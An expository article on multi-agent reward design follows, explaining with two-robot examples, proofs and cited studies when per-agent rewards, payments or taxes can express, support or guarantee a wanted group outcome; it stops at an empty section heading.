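# Group-level outcomes that no per-agent objective can express

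## What it means for individual objectives to miss a group outcome

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, or agents, acting in a shared environment. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars, automated traders and teams of language models. Whoever builds or regulates such a system usually cares about some group outcome, a property of what all the agents do together, such as traffic spreading evenly over two roads or all users waiting about equally long. But the designer has to bring about this outcome by choosing each agent's own reward or utility function, called its per-agent objective, which its training or pay gives it reason to maximise.

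Sometimes no available choice of individual objectives will produce the intended group outcome. Concern about this has grown with work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that an agent can perfectly match a specification of good individual behaviour and still take part in collective dynamics that produce harm. Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that alignment has to be established anew at each level, from single systems to groups to societies. Most of the relevant mathematics is older and comes from game theory, reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) and mechanism design (the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants). Researchers in these fields require a reward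 to meet different conditions, so "no reward works" can mean several things.

### Two agents and two roads

Two delivery robots, A and B, leave the same depot each morning. Two equally long roads, north and south, lead to the customers, and a road clogs if both robots take it. The designer wants one robot on each road and does not mind which goes where. Each robot chooses without knowing the other's choice.

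A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. There is only one situation here, so a robot's policy is a single number, the probability that it takes the north road: *p* for A and *q* for B. A joint policy lists one policy for every agent, here the pair (*p*, *q*). After the drive, each robot receives a reward, a number that may depend on its own action, the other robot's action and the state of the environment. Each robot aims for the highest expected reward, the average over whatever is random. In tasks with many steps, it aims for the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

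Suppose both robots receive 1 when they take different roads and 0 when they take the same one. The expected reward of each is then

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

To predict what the robots will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes it as a point where one more step of policy improvement on any single agent changes nothing. If A always goes north, B earns 1 by going south and 0 by going north, so B goes south, and A then has no reason to switch. That is one equilibrium, and a second has A going south and B going north. In a third, each robot tosses a fair coin to choose its road. When B goes north half the time, A expects ½ on either road, so A can't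 do better by changing its policy alone, and the same holds for B. In that equilibrium, the robots end up on the same road half the time on average.

This is an anti-coordination game, in which players do well by choosing differently from each other. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) places such games beside the congestion games that Rosenthal introduced in 1973, in which each player's payoff depends on how many others use the same resource.

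### Three questions about a reward

Did the reward for splitting up succeed? That depends on what the designer was asking of it.

An outcome is expressible if some permitted reward makes the wanted behaviours optimal and all others worse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that, even with a single agent, some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current state and action. One of these tasks is to use each of two actions in exactly one of two states (the next section gives the proof). The equivalent test for a group is whether a single reward could express the outcome to a central controller who picks the whole joint policy. The split passes this test, since the two ways of splitting score 1 and every other pair (*p*, *q*) scores less.

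Without a central controller, a designer has to ask which outcomes occur in equilibrium. A supported outcome occurs in at least one Nash equilibrium. Economists call this partial implementation, and *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) requires only this. A guaranteed outcome occurs in every equilibrium, and at least one equilibrium must exist. Economists call this full implementation, which *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) treats as a separate, further aim. Under the reward above, the split is supported but not guaranteed, because of the coin-tossing equilibrium.

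A designer can sometimes guarantee an outcome that is inexpressible, so these notions don't form a hierarchy with expressibility at the bottom. Suppose the designer wants each robot to take the north road exactly half the time, perhaps to spread the wear on the tarmac. Hold B's policy fixed, and let A's average reward be *a* on the north road and *b* on the south road. If A takes the north road with probability *p*, its expected reward is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. This is a straight line in *p*, so it is either flat or highest at one of its ends. No reward of this kind therefore makes *p* = ½ better than every other policy, and the half-and-half outcome is inexpressible. But the designer can guarantee it by giving A a reward of 1 for being on the same road as B and −1 otherwise, and giving B the reverse. This is the game of matching pennies, and in its only Nash equilibrium both robots choose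 each road with probability ½.

Learning agents may not reach an equilibrium even where one exists. Garrido-Merchán notes that in matching pennies, an algorithm limited to definite (non-random) choices will keep cycling through the four combinations for as long as training lasts. Hart and Mas-Colell proved a more general limit in 2003. If each agent can respond to its own payoffs and the others' visible behaviour, but not to the others' payoffs, then no fixed, memoryless and deterministic adjustment rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when each game has only one equilibrium. The theorem does not cover agents that randomise and remember the past two rounds, and such agents can find equilibria in definite choices wherever these exist.

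Another approach is to aim for a kind of equilibrium that simple learners do reach. In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) construct rules under which the wanted outcome is the only correlated equilibrium, a looser kind of equilibrium in which agents may act on private recommendations drawn from one shared random source. In their simulated trades between a buyer and a seller, agents reached the wanted outcome just by shifting towards actions they regretted not having taken.

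Language models face the same problem without any further training. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one-round games with no communication, telling each copy only that its counterpart ran the same model. They scored the results so that 0 was the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 the best joint result and −1 the worst joint result. The payoffs supported a good outcome for every model, but only some models reached it. Games that called for different actions were the hardest. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 on them, although the same models did well when the copies had to choose the same action. The two frontier models mostly did well on both kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on the games that called for different actions.

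### Why not give every agent the group's goal?

The obvious remedy is to give every agent the same team reward, based on a measure of the group's success. The robots already had such a reward. A team reward always solves part of the problem, because the joint policy with the highest expected team reward is a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could gain by changing only its own policy, the change would raise the shared reward, so the joint policy would not have been the best. A team reward therefore makes a group outcome an equilibrium whenever the outcome amounts to maximising an expected score that the designer can measure and give to every agent.

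Garrido-Merchán gives the example of warehouse robots whose central scheduler sees everything and issues every command, which is a single-agent problem with a very long list of actions. Sharing credit can also matter a great deal in learning. In a simulated kitchen where only one of two cooks could reach the ingredients, *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) compared shared credit for intermediate steps with credit for the acting cook alone. The cooks learned to cooperate under shared credit, but when only the acting cook got credit, the cook with the ingredients stopped supplying them and the return fell to 0.4.

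Bad equilibria remain, however. The coin-tossing equilibrium on the two roads is fragile, since as soon as one robot leans slightly north the other does best to go south. Others are sturdier. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which two agents share the following reward:

| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 | B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| A plays 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| A plays 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

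A controller that chooses both agents' actions picks (0, 0) and gets a reward of 10. If A instead learns alone while B is still trying its actions at random, A's average reward is −3.33 for action 0, −4.67 for action 1 and 1.33 for action 2. Action 2 looks best to A, and by symmetry to B, so the pair settles at (2, 2) and gets 4. Neither agent can then do better by changing only its own action. They miss the best outcome because action 0 has the largest penalty for a mismatch, which lowers its average reward against a random partner.

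A team reward can also be hard to learn from in a large group. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early survey, describes experiments in which 168 agents each chose a night to visit a bar of limited capacity. The survey expects a reward shared by all of them to be hard for any one agent to learn from, because a single agent's choice barely changes it. Rewards that arrive only when everybody has finished are even harder to learn from. In the experiments in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned optimal policies only when they received extra reward for their own parts. A later section covers the usual fix, the difference reward, which gives an agent the group's score minus what the score would have been without that agent.

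Who owns the agents also affects whether a designer can choose their objectives. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, distinguishes a swarm of rescue drones, whose designer can program any objective into them, from privately owned self-driving cars, each trying to get its passenger home. He also gives the example of ride-hailing drivers, who wait where fares are good, while the platform may want every district covered. A designer cannot install a team reward in someone else's agent, and can only add tolls, payments and rules to the objectives the agent already has.

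Finally, a team reward does not help with the half-and-half outcome. Its expected value is still linear in each robot's own probability, so some joint policy in which every robot makes a definite choice always scores at least as well as any mixture. Goals about averages or probabilities need something other than a team reward.

### Always relative to the permitted rewards

For the same two robots, whether individual rewards can guarantee the split depends on which rewards the designer may use. If each robot can have a different reward, rewarding A for going north and B for going south guarantees the split, because each robot then has one best choice whatever the other does. The guarantee is lost if the robots are interchangeable and must share a single reward rule based only on a robot's own road. If going north earns the higher reward, both go north. If the rewards are equal, every joint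 policy is an equilibrium, including those that put both robots on the same road.

The formal results also depend on which rewards are allowed. Abel and colleagues proved their limits for a reward that is a single number and ignores history. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Similarly, according to *K-Implementation* (2011), a large enough promised payment can lead agents to any desired behaviour in a finite game where everyone knows everyone's payoffs, but this no longer holds once some of that information is private. A claim that no per-agent objective can express an outcome is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of rewards the designer may use. Six restrictions matter in the cases that follow.

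- What the reward can observe. A designer who can measure only each robot's own road cannot pay for a split as such. It matters as well whether the rule may treat A and B differently.
- Memory. If the reward depends only on today's roads, the designer cannot pay the robots for taking turns.
- Budget balance, the requirement that the rewards add up exactly to the value the group produced. A split worth 10 does not leave enough to pay each robot 10.
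- Private information. Perhaps only A's owner knows how urgent A's parcel is, and the payment has to rest on what the owner reports.
- Additivity. A score made by adding one term for A's road and one for B's cannot rank both ways of splitting above both ways of crowding. Rewards summed over separate steps run into the same trouble.
- Independent choice by the agents. Suppose the designer wants a split every single day and also wants each robot on the north road half the time. Robots that randomise separately both go north with probability *pq*, which has to be zero, so one of them never goes north at all. One coin toss that both robots can see solves the problem, with no change to either reward.

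## Doing exactly one of each: a task no reward function expresses

Suppose a single delivery robot makes two trips a day, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and the designer wants it to use each of two roads once a day, in either order. The reward for each trip may depend on the time of day and the road but not on earlier trips. Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward exists for a version of this task with two states instead of two trips.

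"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" examines the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. This requires describing the goal without mentioning rewards, and the paper's simplest description is a set of acceptable policies. These policies are deterministic, meaning that they pick one action in each state. If 1 stands for north and 2 for south, with the morning's road first, the robot has four such policies: 11, 12, 21 and 22. The acceptable set is {12, 21}.

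A policy's value is its expected sum of rewards from the starting state, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t* for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward function expresses the task if policies 12 and 21 share the highest value and 11 and 22 have lower values.

### Why every reward fails

Let *m* be the discounted number of mornings and *n* the discounted number of afternoons. With γ = 0.9 and a first trip in the morning, *m* is about 5.26 and *n* about 4.74, whichever roads the robot takes. If going north earns *x*₁ in the morning and *y*₁ in the afternoon, and going south earns *x*₂ and *y*₂, then

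*V*₁₁ = *mx*₁ + *ny*₁ and *V*₂₂ = *mx*₂ + *ny*₂,

*V*₁₂ = *mx*₁ + *ny*₂ and *V*₂₁ = *mx*₂ + *ny*₁.

Both pairs contain the same four terms, so

*V*₁₁ + *V*₂₂ = *V*₁₂ + *V*₂₁.

Suppose 12 and 21 are both optimal, with value *V*\*. Then *V*₁₁ and *V*₂₂ add up to 2*V*\*. Neither can exceed *V*\*, so both equal *V*\*. Any reward that makes the two wanted policies optimal therefore makes the two unwanted ones optimal too.

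A designer might loosen the requirement and let the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one. The equation rules this out too, because *V*₁₂ + *V*₂₁ would have to be larger than *V*₁₁ + *V*₂₂. The looser requirement does help with other tasks, such as letting the robot do anything except go south twice. No reward can make 11, 12 and 21 equal in value without raising 22 to the same level, but a slightly higher reward for going north makes 22 worse than the other three.

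Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor would not help, and neither would changing how actions lead from one state to the next. If 12 and 21 are both optimal and each reaches both states, then both actions are optimal in each state, so 11 and 22 are optimal too. If a policy never reaches the second state, its value cannot depend on what it would do there, so no reward can separate it from the unwanted policy that differs only in that state.

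The same reasoning shows which tasks a reward function can express. In an environment where every policy visits every state, the optimal deterministic policies are all those that pick a best action in each state. They form a product set, which contains every policy that can be made by choosing one allowed action in each state. Any product set can also be expressed, by giving a reward of 1 for allowed actions and 0 for all others. The set {12, 21} is not a product set, because allowing both roads on both trips also allows 11 and 22. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid is inexpressible for the same reason.

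*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. The original proof shows only that some environments do. In an environment with a single state, for instance, any list of actions is a product set, so every task is expressible.

### Two agents rewarded for their own actions

Abel and colleagues considered only one agent, but their argument extends to two. Suppose that two robots, A and B, make one trip each, instead of one robot making both, and that each robot's reward depends only on its own road. Let *O*_A be the set of roads that earn A the most, and *O*_B the same for B. The optimal joint choices are all the pairs in which A's road is in *O*_A and B's is in *O*_B. If (north, south) and (south, north) are both optimal, then *O*_A and *O*_B each contain both roads, so (north, north) and (south,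 south) are optimal as well.

As before, the designer can get one particular split by giving each robot a different reward. But these rewards cannot express that either split is acceptable, which matters if the designer wants the robots to be free to swap roads.

The shared reward for taking different roads removes the obstacle because it is not a sum of one term for A and one for B. A later section covers the equilibria such rewards create. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) makes a related point about learning, though only in a proof sketch: when an agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, improving that reward gives the agent no information about how its choices interact with other agents' choices.

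Even with the right reward, a learning algorithm can reintroduce the product set. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studied the same game of choosing different actions. Many popular algorithms learn a separate score for each agent's actions and have each agent take its highest-scoring action. Fu and colleagues proved that no such scores can represent this game, and the three algorithms they tried never fitted its four payoffs exactly. Agents that adjusted separate policies directly could learn to choose different actions, but two agents sharing one policy could not. If the shared policy picks the first action with probability α, the agents' actions differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most ½.

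Identical agents need some source of difference besides the reward. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) had each agent draw a random number and broadcast it, which gave the agents a new ranking at every step. Pairs trained this way always chose different actions, while the deterministic baselines did so about half the time. But agents trained in pairs with three actions available failed when a third agent joined them.

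### A programme that finds a reward or rules one out

The designer of a larger task cannot check every policy by hand. Abel and colleagues give a procedure that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies, determines whether any reward function expresses the task and, if so, returns one. It uses each policy's occupancy measure, which records the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward. Comparing two policies therefore gives a linear condition on the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear conditions, can handle all the comparisons together.

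1. List the fringe, meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy.
3. Do the same for each fringe policy.
4. Treat the reward for each state and action as an unknown, and require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
5. Require every fringe policy to have a value at least ε lower.
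6. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. (This needs a cap on the size of the rewards, since doubling them all would double ε.)
7. If the largest ε is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

Checking only the fringe saves much work. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but only 20 differ from any given policy in exactly one state. Checking the fringe is enough because a series of improving one-state changes leads from any non-optimal policy to an optimal one. Suppose all the optimal policies were unacceptable. A series of improvements from an acceptable policy would then have to pass through the fringe, which is impossible because values there are lower. So some acceptable policy is optimal, and by step 4 they all are. Likewise, a series of improvements from an unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe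 before it reaches the acceptable set, so that policy is no better than one on the fringe.

For the delivery robot, the fringe is {11, 22}. Step 5 requires *V*₁₁ + ε ≤ *V*₁₂ and *V*₂₂ + ε ≤ *V*₂₁. Adding these gives *V*₁₁ + *V*₂₂ + 2ε ≤ *V*₁₂ + *V*₂₁. The two sums are equal, so ε cannot be positive, and the programme outputs that no reward exists.

If rewards can be any number, the procedure runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Abel and colleagues prove that a version with only finitely many reward levels is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. The designer also has to know the environment. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms by pressing one of two buttons, and the designer wants it to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. If button 1 means "stay" and button 2 means "switch", the agent should end up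 in room 1, and a reward for being there works. If the buttons are swapped, the agent should end up in room 2, so no reward that depends only on the room works in both cases.

### How often tasks turn out to be inexpressible

Abel and colleagues checked whether such failures are rare by running the programme on 200 random tasks for each setting. The environment had four states and three actions, and the task had two acceptable policies, except when they were varying one of those numbers. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks was clearly higher under the looser requirement, which lets acceptable policies differ in value, and it fell as the number of acceptable policies grew.

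The most striking trend was that fewer tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. To vary this difference, the researchers took one policy and tossed a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to replace its action. Abel and colleagues warn that their trends may depend on the environments they sampled, but product sets give a general reason to expect this one. Two policies that differ in one state form a product set. If they differ in two states and both are optimal, the two mixtures of them are also optimal, as in the robot example. With four states and three actions, there are 3,240 pairs of deterministic policies, and only 324 of them, or one in ten, differ in exactly one state. In an environment where every policy visits every state, only those pairs are expressible with equal values.

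### Richer ways to state the task

One way round the problem is to use several Markov rewards and set a minimum total for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Shuwa Miura) gives a solution with two rewards. In the robot's case, a trip south adds 1 to the first reward and subtracts 1 from the second, while a trip north changes neither. A policy is acceptable if its discounted totals are at least 2 for the first reward and at least −8 for the second, so the discounted number of trips south must be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, that number is 4.74 for policy 12, 5.26 for 21, 0 for 11 and 10 for 22, so only 12 and 21 are acceptable.

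Miura also explains geometrically when this works. If each policy's occupancy measure is plotted as a point, suitable rewards and minimums exist exactly when no unacceptable policy lies inside the smallest convex shape containing all the acceptable ones. For a single reward with a minimum, that shape must not touch the corresponding shape around the unacceptable policies. The robot's four policies are the corners of a parallelogram, with the acceptable pair at opposite corners. One reward fails because the two diagonals cross. Two rewards succeed because neither unacceptable corner lies on the diagonal joining the acceptable ones. Deterministic policies are always at corners, so the method works for any set of them unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same occupancy measure.

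Policies that randomise are harder to exclude. A robot that tosses a fair coin before every trip sits exactly where the diagonals cross. It scores 5 and passes, although it takes the same road twice on half of all days. The minimums constrain only averages. (Several rewards at once are also a natural way to represent several users' interests, which a later section covers.)

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective and checked, for every pair, whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. They used a version of the one-of-each task as a test case. Adding a bonus for how random a policy is in each state, a common technique called regularisation, did not make the task expressible, because the bonuses also add up state by state. Three other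 methods could express it.

The first method is a reward machine, a reward rule with a small memory. Here it stores the previous action and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next one is different. The second method applies a nonlinear function to the expected total reward. The robot gets −1 for going north in the morning or south in the afternoon and +1 for the other two trips, and its score is the absolute value of the expected total. The third is linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, in which the designer can require each action to be followed by the other. The table gives the scores for γ = 0.9.

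| Specification | 12 or 21 | 11 or 22 | Coin toss before every trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips south between 2 and 8 | 4.74 or 5.26 (passes) | 0 or 10 (fails) | 5 (passes) |
| Reward machine | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Absolute value of expected total | 10 | 0.53 | 0 |

The absolute value also works for two robots on a single trip. Robot A gets +1 for going north and −1 for going south, and robot B gets the reverse. The total is 2 or −2 when they split up and 0 when they go the same way, so its absolute value separates the two cases even though the total cannot.

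Subramani and colleagues found that reward machines, temporal logic and nonlinear functions of the expected total can each express rankings that the other two cannot. For example, a temporal logic formula is either true or false of a history, so in an environment without chance it cannot rank three deterministic policies in strict order. They suspect that the most expressive methods are generally intractable to optimise.

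In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) studied lexicographic rewards, where a second reward matters only when the first is tied. They found that optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike when the designer sets minimums. But lexicographic rewards cannot express doing exactly one of each. Their values still add up across states, so the equation that rules out a single reward rules them out too.

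### What changes without the assumptions

Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment, deterministic policies and rewards that ignore history. Finiteness matters least for the negative result, because two states are enough to produce the failure and a larger or infinite environment can contain those two states. It matters more for the linear programme, which needs a finite list of unknown rewards.

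The task remains inexpressible even if policies can randomise, because any mixture of optimal actions is also optimal. Randomisation also introduces new tasks that no reward function can express, such as the half-and-half outcome from the previous section. Miura's guarantee no longer holds under randomisation, as the coin-tossing robot shows.

Letting the reward depend on history solves the problem, but Abel and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length, which makes general history-based rewards hard to learn from. A reward machine limits this growth by storing only a few facts. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) instead adds a running total to the state. Abel and Ho note that this makes it possible to aim for a total within a chosen range.

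Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that a Markov reward, which ignores history, can represent a designer's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists them as completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference. The first four are the usual conditions for ranking gambles by expected utility. A preference for one of each can satisfy them, since a reward machine gives every history a score and ranks policies by their average score. It violates the fifth, which requires that putting the same first step before two futures only multiplies the difference in their values by γ. For the robot, going south in the afternoon is better than going north only if it spent the morning on the north road.

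In a team, a reward with memory still has to be divided among the agents. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) sets out when this is possible. If the agents' own reward machines, run in parallel, reproduce the team's machine, and the agents stay synchronised on the events they share, then the team succeeds exactly when every agent completes its part. If two agents each succeed with probability 0.9, the team succeeds with probability between 0.8 and 0.9. The task "one on each road" cannot be divided this way if neither robot ever learns which road the other took. The two valid splits are not a product set, because letting each robot take either road also lets both take the same one. If B can observe A's choice before setting out, the task can be divided by having A take either road and B take the other.

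## Using rewards and taxes to leave only the wanted equilibrium

The shared reward for taking different roads makes a split an equilibrium but does not guarantee it, because both robots tossing coins is also an equilibrium. A designer who can make each agent's reward depend on everyone's actions would aim to make the wanted joint policy the only equilibrium. Agents would then reach that policy by any method that finds an equilibrium.

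### Which joint policies can stand alone

In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) study two-player zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain always equals the other's loss. They prove that a designer can set payoffs that make a given pair of strategies the only equilibrium exactly when both strategies use the same number of actions with positive probability. The designer can also cap the size of the payoffs at *b* and choose the value of the game, meaning the first agent's expected payoff in equilibrium, as long as that value lies strictly between −*b* and *b*.

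Suppose the designer wants robot A always to go north and robot B to toss a fair coin. Rewards and taxes cannot make this the only equilibrium, because A uses one road and B uses two. B will toss a coin only if both roads give it the same reward while A is on the north road, but then B is equally happy with any other probability *q* of going north. A's loss from switching to the south road is linear in *q*, and it must be at least zero at *q* = ½, or A would switch. The loss is therefore also at least zero for every *q* on at least one side of ½, and each of those values gives another equilibrium. For example, suppose A gets 0 on the north road whatever B does, and on the south road gets 1 if B is north and −3 if B is south. A then expects 4*q* − 3 from going south, so it stays north for every *q* up to ¾.

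Wu and colleagues give two conditions that together make a target the only equilibrium. Under the indifference condition, every action that an agent is meant to use earns it the same against the other agent's target policy, and every other action earns it strictly less. (An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires only that other actions earn no more.)

The invertibility condition rules out neighbouring mixtures like those in the example. Suppose A uses *k* actions and B uses *l*. B's probabilities must add up to 1 and make A's *k* actions equally good, at some common value *v*. That gives *k* + 1 linear equations in *l* + 1 unknowns, which are B's probabilities and *v*. If *l* is larger than *k*, there are too few equations to determine B's policy, and if *k* is larger, there are too few to determine A's. So *k* must equal *l*, and the equations must also be independent, which means that their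 coefficient matrix has an inverse. Equal numbers alone are not enough, because if every payoff is 0, both robots are indifferent and every joint policy is an equilibrium.

Wu and colleagues extend the game of rock-paper-scissors to show that suitable payoffs exist for every target in which both agents use the same number of actions, *k*. The *k* actions are arranged in a circle, and the target has A play action *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and B play action *j* with probability *q*ⱼ. When A plays *i* and B plays *j*, A loses *c*/(*p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ) if *j* is one place after *i* in the circle, wins that amount if *j* is two places after *i*, and gets 0 otherwise. If only one agent plays an action outside its target, that agent loses 1. The constant *c* is small enough to keep every payoff between −1 and 1.

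Dividing by the probabilities makes the payoffs cancel on average. When A plays action *i*, B plays the next action, *j*, with probability *q*ⱼ, which gives A an expected loss of *c*/*p*ᵢ. B may also play the action after *j*, which gives A an expected gain of the same size, so each of A's target actions has an average payoff of 0. The payoffs cancel for B in the same way.

With only two actions, "the action after that" is the action A itself is playing. Suppose A should go north three-quarters of the time and B half the time. Then *c* is ⅛, and A receives the following payoffs, while B receives the opposite:

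| | B north | B south |
|---|---|---|
| A north | ⅓ | −⅓ |
| A south | −1 | 1 |

A is indifferent only if B goes north half the time, and B is indifferent only if A goes north three-quarters of the time. Matching pennies is the version in which both probabilities are ½.

A designer who starts from an existing game will usually want to change as little as possible. Wu and colleagues describe two firms that bottle water from the same spring. The first firm has a filter that can handle one polluter but not two, and the second has no filter. In the only equilibrium, each firm pollutes half the time. The first pollutes because pollution by one firm spoils only its rival's water, and the second pollutes because pollution by both firms overwhelms the first firm's filter. A government can make "neither pollutes" the only equilibrium by changing a single payoff. It fines the first firm for polluting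 alone and gives the money to the second, which lowers the first firm's advantage in that case from 1 to −0.01. Neither firm then pollutes, so nobody pays the fine.

The designer can also change payoffs to make a game fair. In a simplified version of the finger-guessing game Morra, the second player wins 1/12 per round on average. Changing three payoffs slightly reduces this to 0 without changing either player's equilibrium policy. For larger games, Wu and colleagues first find the smallest change without the invertibility condition, then add a small random multiple of the extended rock-paper-scissors payoffs, which restores invertibility with probability 1. This took about ten seconds on a laptop for games with 512 actions per player. In games with many steps, both agents must use the same number of actions as each other in every state at every step.

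The results do not cover general games, in which both agents can gain or lose together, and Wu and colleagues leave those to future work. The two conditions are no longer enough there. Give robot A 1 when the roads differ and 0 when they are the same. If B gets the opposite, tossing coins is the only equilibrium. If B gets the same reward as A, tossing coins still meets both conditions, but the two splits are equilibria as well. (The target in which only B tosses a coin fails in general games too, since the straight-line argument never used the zero-sum assumption.)

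Zero-sum rewards also cannot make the two splits the only equilibria in definite choices. In a zero-sum game, A's policy from one equilibrium and B's policy from another always form an equilibrium. So if (north, south) and (south, north) were both equilibria, (north, north) and (south, south) would be too, giving the product set from the previous section.

### Paying robots to keep apart

Many group outcomes, such as robots never colliding, concern what happens over time. Linear temporal logic can state them with operators such as "always" and "eventually". "Always eventually *p*" means that *p* happens infinitely often. In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019) asked when a designer with a limited budget can add payments to a game so that such a formula holds in some equilibrium, or in every equilibrium. The agents in their model maximise their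 average payoff over an endless run, and each payment goes to a particular agent for visiting a particular state.

An extended version, *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024), includes an example with two robots on a grid three squares wide and two deep. Each robot shuttles forever between its own pair of opposite corners. A trip takes two moves and can go through either middle square. A robot loses 1 for each move and gains 3 on arrival, so it averages ½ per move by either route. If both robots always use the same middle square, they can meet there on every trip. This is an equilibrium because neither robot can raise its average by taking the other route.

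The designer removes the problem with small bonuses. The first robot gets an extra 1 whenever it arrives through one middle square, and the second gets an extra 1 whenever it arrives through the other. Each robot can now average 1 per move only on its own route, so in every equilibrium the robots end up on separate routes. They may still wander at first, because a finite number of moves does not affect an average over an endless run.

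To find out whether suitable payments exist, Gutierrez and colleagues calculate how much each agent could guarantee itself if all the others worked together against it. A course of play can occur in equilibrium exactly when no agent could guarantee itself more by deviating, because the others can then deter any deviation by threatening to punish the agent that deviates. An algorithm can therefore guess a payment scheme within the budget and look for a course of play that meets this condition and satisfies the formula.

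Supporting a formula and guaranteeing it are both PSPACE-complete problems, so an algorithm can solve them with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, though its running time may grow exponentially. By this measure, designing the payments is no harder than checking whether a system without incentives can satisfy a formula. For a restricted class of formulas, which state that if some events keep recurring then so do others, supporting the formula is NP-complete, and guaranteeing it belongs to a class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

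### When agents put their own goals first

Payments are less powerful when agents care about something else more. In *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023) gave each agent a goal of its own in temporal logic and assumed that it tries to keep its costs down only as a second priority. If *c*\* is the highest average cost an agent could incur, its utility is

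1 + *c*\* − cost if it achieves its goal, and −cost if it does not.

Achieving the goal is therefore worth at least 1, and missing it is worth at most 0. The designer can tax combinations of states and actions, as a road toll does, but no tax will make an agent give up its goal.

Taxes can only select among equilibria that the agents' goals already allow. An agent that could achieve its goal by changing its policy would do so whatever the cost, so every equilibrium under taxes is also an equilibrium of the same game without costs. The designer can support any of these cost-free equilibria with taxes that make all actions equally expensive, because the agents then choose only by their goals.

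Guaranteeing an outcome can require taxes that depend on history. Hyland and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents jointly move between four states, which differ in whether two statements, *p* and *q*, are true. One way to picture the game is to read *p* as "a parcel arrives" and *q* as "someone signs for it":

| State | Parcel arrives (*p*) | Someone signs (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no |
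| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |

Both agents want parcels to keep arriving forever. The designer wants *p* and *q* to always occur together, so the agents should never enter states 2 or 3. Alternating between states 0 and 1 would satisfy everyone. But the agents could also visit state 2 a few times before alternating forever.

A fixed tax, which always charges the same amount for a given action in a given state, cannot remove such equilibria. If a single visit to state 2 costs an agent 1,000, its average cost rises by 1 over 1,000 steps, by 0.001 over a million steps, and by nothing over an endless run.

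Hyland and colleagues instead use a tax rule with a small memory, like the reward machine in the previous section, that records whether the agents have ever entered state 2 or 3. After the first visit, every action carries a heavy tax forever, so each agent's average cost is at least *c*\* + 1. At least one agent can always avoid this by changing its own policy to prevent the visit while parcels still arrive. So no joint policy that enters state 2 or 3 is an equilibrium, but alternating between states 0 and 1 still is. As with the fine on the water firm, the agents never pay the heavy tax in equilibrium.

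### Which equilibria taxes can remove

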